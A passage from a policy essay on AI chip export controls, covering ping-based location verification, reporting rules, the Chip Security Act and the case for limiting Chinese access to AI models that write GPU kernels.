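NVIDIA's dominance makes tracking easier, but its sales records often don't identify the final user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the problem at Georgetown University, says a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching that user. One estimate is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over half the number of Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because it has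 to include undetected smuggling.

Feldgoise and colleagues compared five kinds of location check and judged that only two are good enough at present. One is physical inspection. The other, ping-based verification, works like this:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, so that another device can't answer for it, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

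Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the network may just be busy.

In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, also favours pings and argues that chip makers could add them cheaply through software alone. It suggests combining them with a central register of chips.

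Regulators need to know more than a chip's location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is fair, and it is why IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats the user and the purpose as separate things to verify. But a ping can still reveal that a chip sold to a company in Singapore has left the country, which helps catch smugglers.

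Reporting rules can fill some of the gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CNAS (2025), another US think tank, proposed that companies notify the government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. Current rules are narrower. A company that applies to sell H200s to China has to list the remote users from China and seven other places. Exporters also have to report the chips they send to US companies in the five countries that the November rule singled out.

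### More suppliers

If AI work spreads from NVIDIA to other chips, a shift to AMD would affect these rules the least, because AMD is also an American company and the thresholds apply to its chips too. AMD would have to build its own location checks, and regulators would have two companies to supervise. But smugglers might take more interest in AMD chips. A smuggled MI355X was of little use to a Chinese laboratory that needed a year to get its software running on it, but it becomes more useful if a coding agent can do most of that work in days.

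Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design in their own data centres, so the chips are easy to find. It is harder to find out who uses them, because only the cloud company knows which customers have rented them and perhaps what those customers are doing. Oversight then depends more on checks of cloud customers than on sales records.

Huawei's chips are the main gap, because Huawei has no reason to build in a check that reports to an American server and the US can't make it do so. The US doesn't need to locate Ascend chips in China to enforce its export controls, but the gap would matter for Ascend chips in Malaysia or Egypt, and even more for any international agreement to limit large training runs. Such an agreement would need China to take part in the checks. Otherwise, outsiders would have to estimate Huawei's computing power from factory output, memory supplies and electricity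 use, as Epoch AI already does, with wide margins of error.

For now, the gap is small because Huawei produces much less computing power than NVIDIA. Much more work is likely to move to AMD, Google and Amazon. Their most advanced chips, like NVIDIA's, come mainly from TSMC's factories, so a regulator can monitor the factories instead of the chip designers. The November rule already does some of this. Factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and designers based in some countries now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

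### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in late 2026. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced covered chips by export classification rather than maker, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Switching from NVIDIA to AMD would therefore not avoid its requirements.

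The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the chip bill to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

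The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. It could choose pings, inspections or something else. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. This is a good point, but the department could still order surprise visits.

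NVIDIA has campaigned against kill switches and back doors in its chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill can't be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip works. Under that reading, the US could learn that a chip had reached China but couldn't switch it off.

### Access to the models that write kernels

If AI models can do so much of the porting, the US could try to keep the best ones from Chinese chip makers and labs. American companies already limit access for their own reasons. OpenAI blocked API access from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based.

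In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a control on exporting the weights of some advanced closed models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally removed the control in November 2026. The control would have stopped a company from sending a model abroad, but it did not generally ban foreign customers from using one over the internet. The 2023 export rules cover software for designing or making advanced chips, but that doesn't appear to include kernels, which run on finished chips.

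The best argument for limiting access is that the choice of model makes a big difference on unfamiliar chips. In Zang and colleagues' tests on Iluvatar CoreX's chips, Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than the Chinese model GLM-5.0, although the two models ran in different harnesses. The delay from using a weaker model would also recur with every new chip. If it added three months to each port, a Huawei chip would lose about 8% of its three-year useful life.

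But GLM-5.0 did well on NVIDIA's chips, so it could clearly write kernels. Some of the trouble on Iluvatar's chips came from compiler faults, which Iluvatar can fix. Anyone can download GLM-5.0's weights, and Chinese developers can give such models better documentation and more attempts. They also have good human engineers, and DeepSeek's work on Ascend shows how much a determined company can do with Huawei's help.

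A limit would be hard to enforce too. A provider could train a filter to recognise Huawei's AscendC, but a kernel in Triton or TileLang can look much the same whichever chip it is for. A port wouldn't use enough tokens to stand out either. At 6.6 million tokens per kernel, tuning PyTorch's roughly 900 basic operations would take about 6 billion tokens, less than half of what Zang and colleagues used in their study. A Chinese company could buy that much through a reseller or a foreign partner.

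Unlike a chip, a kernel can be copied, which weakens the case further. Once somebody publishes a kernel, any company can use it, and US export rules generally don't cover published software. DeepSeek has already published its Ascend kernels. Limits on access would probably delay some Chinese ports by a few months, mainly for the first company to attempt each one.
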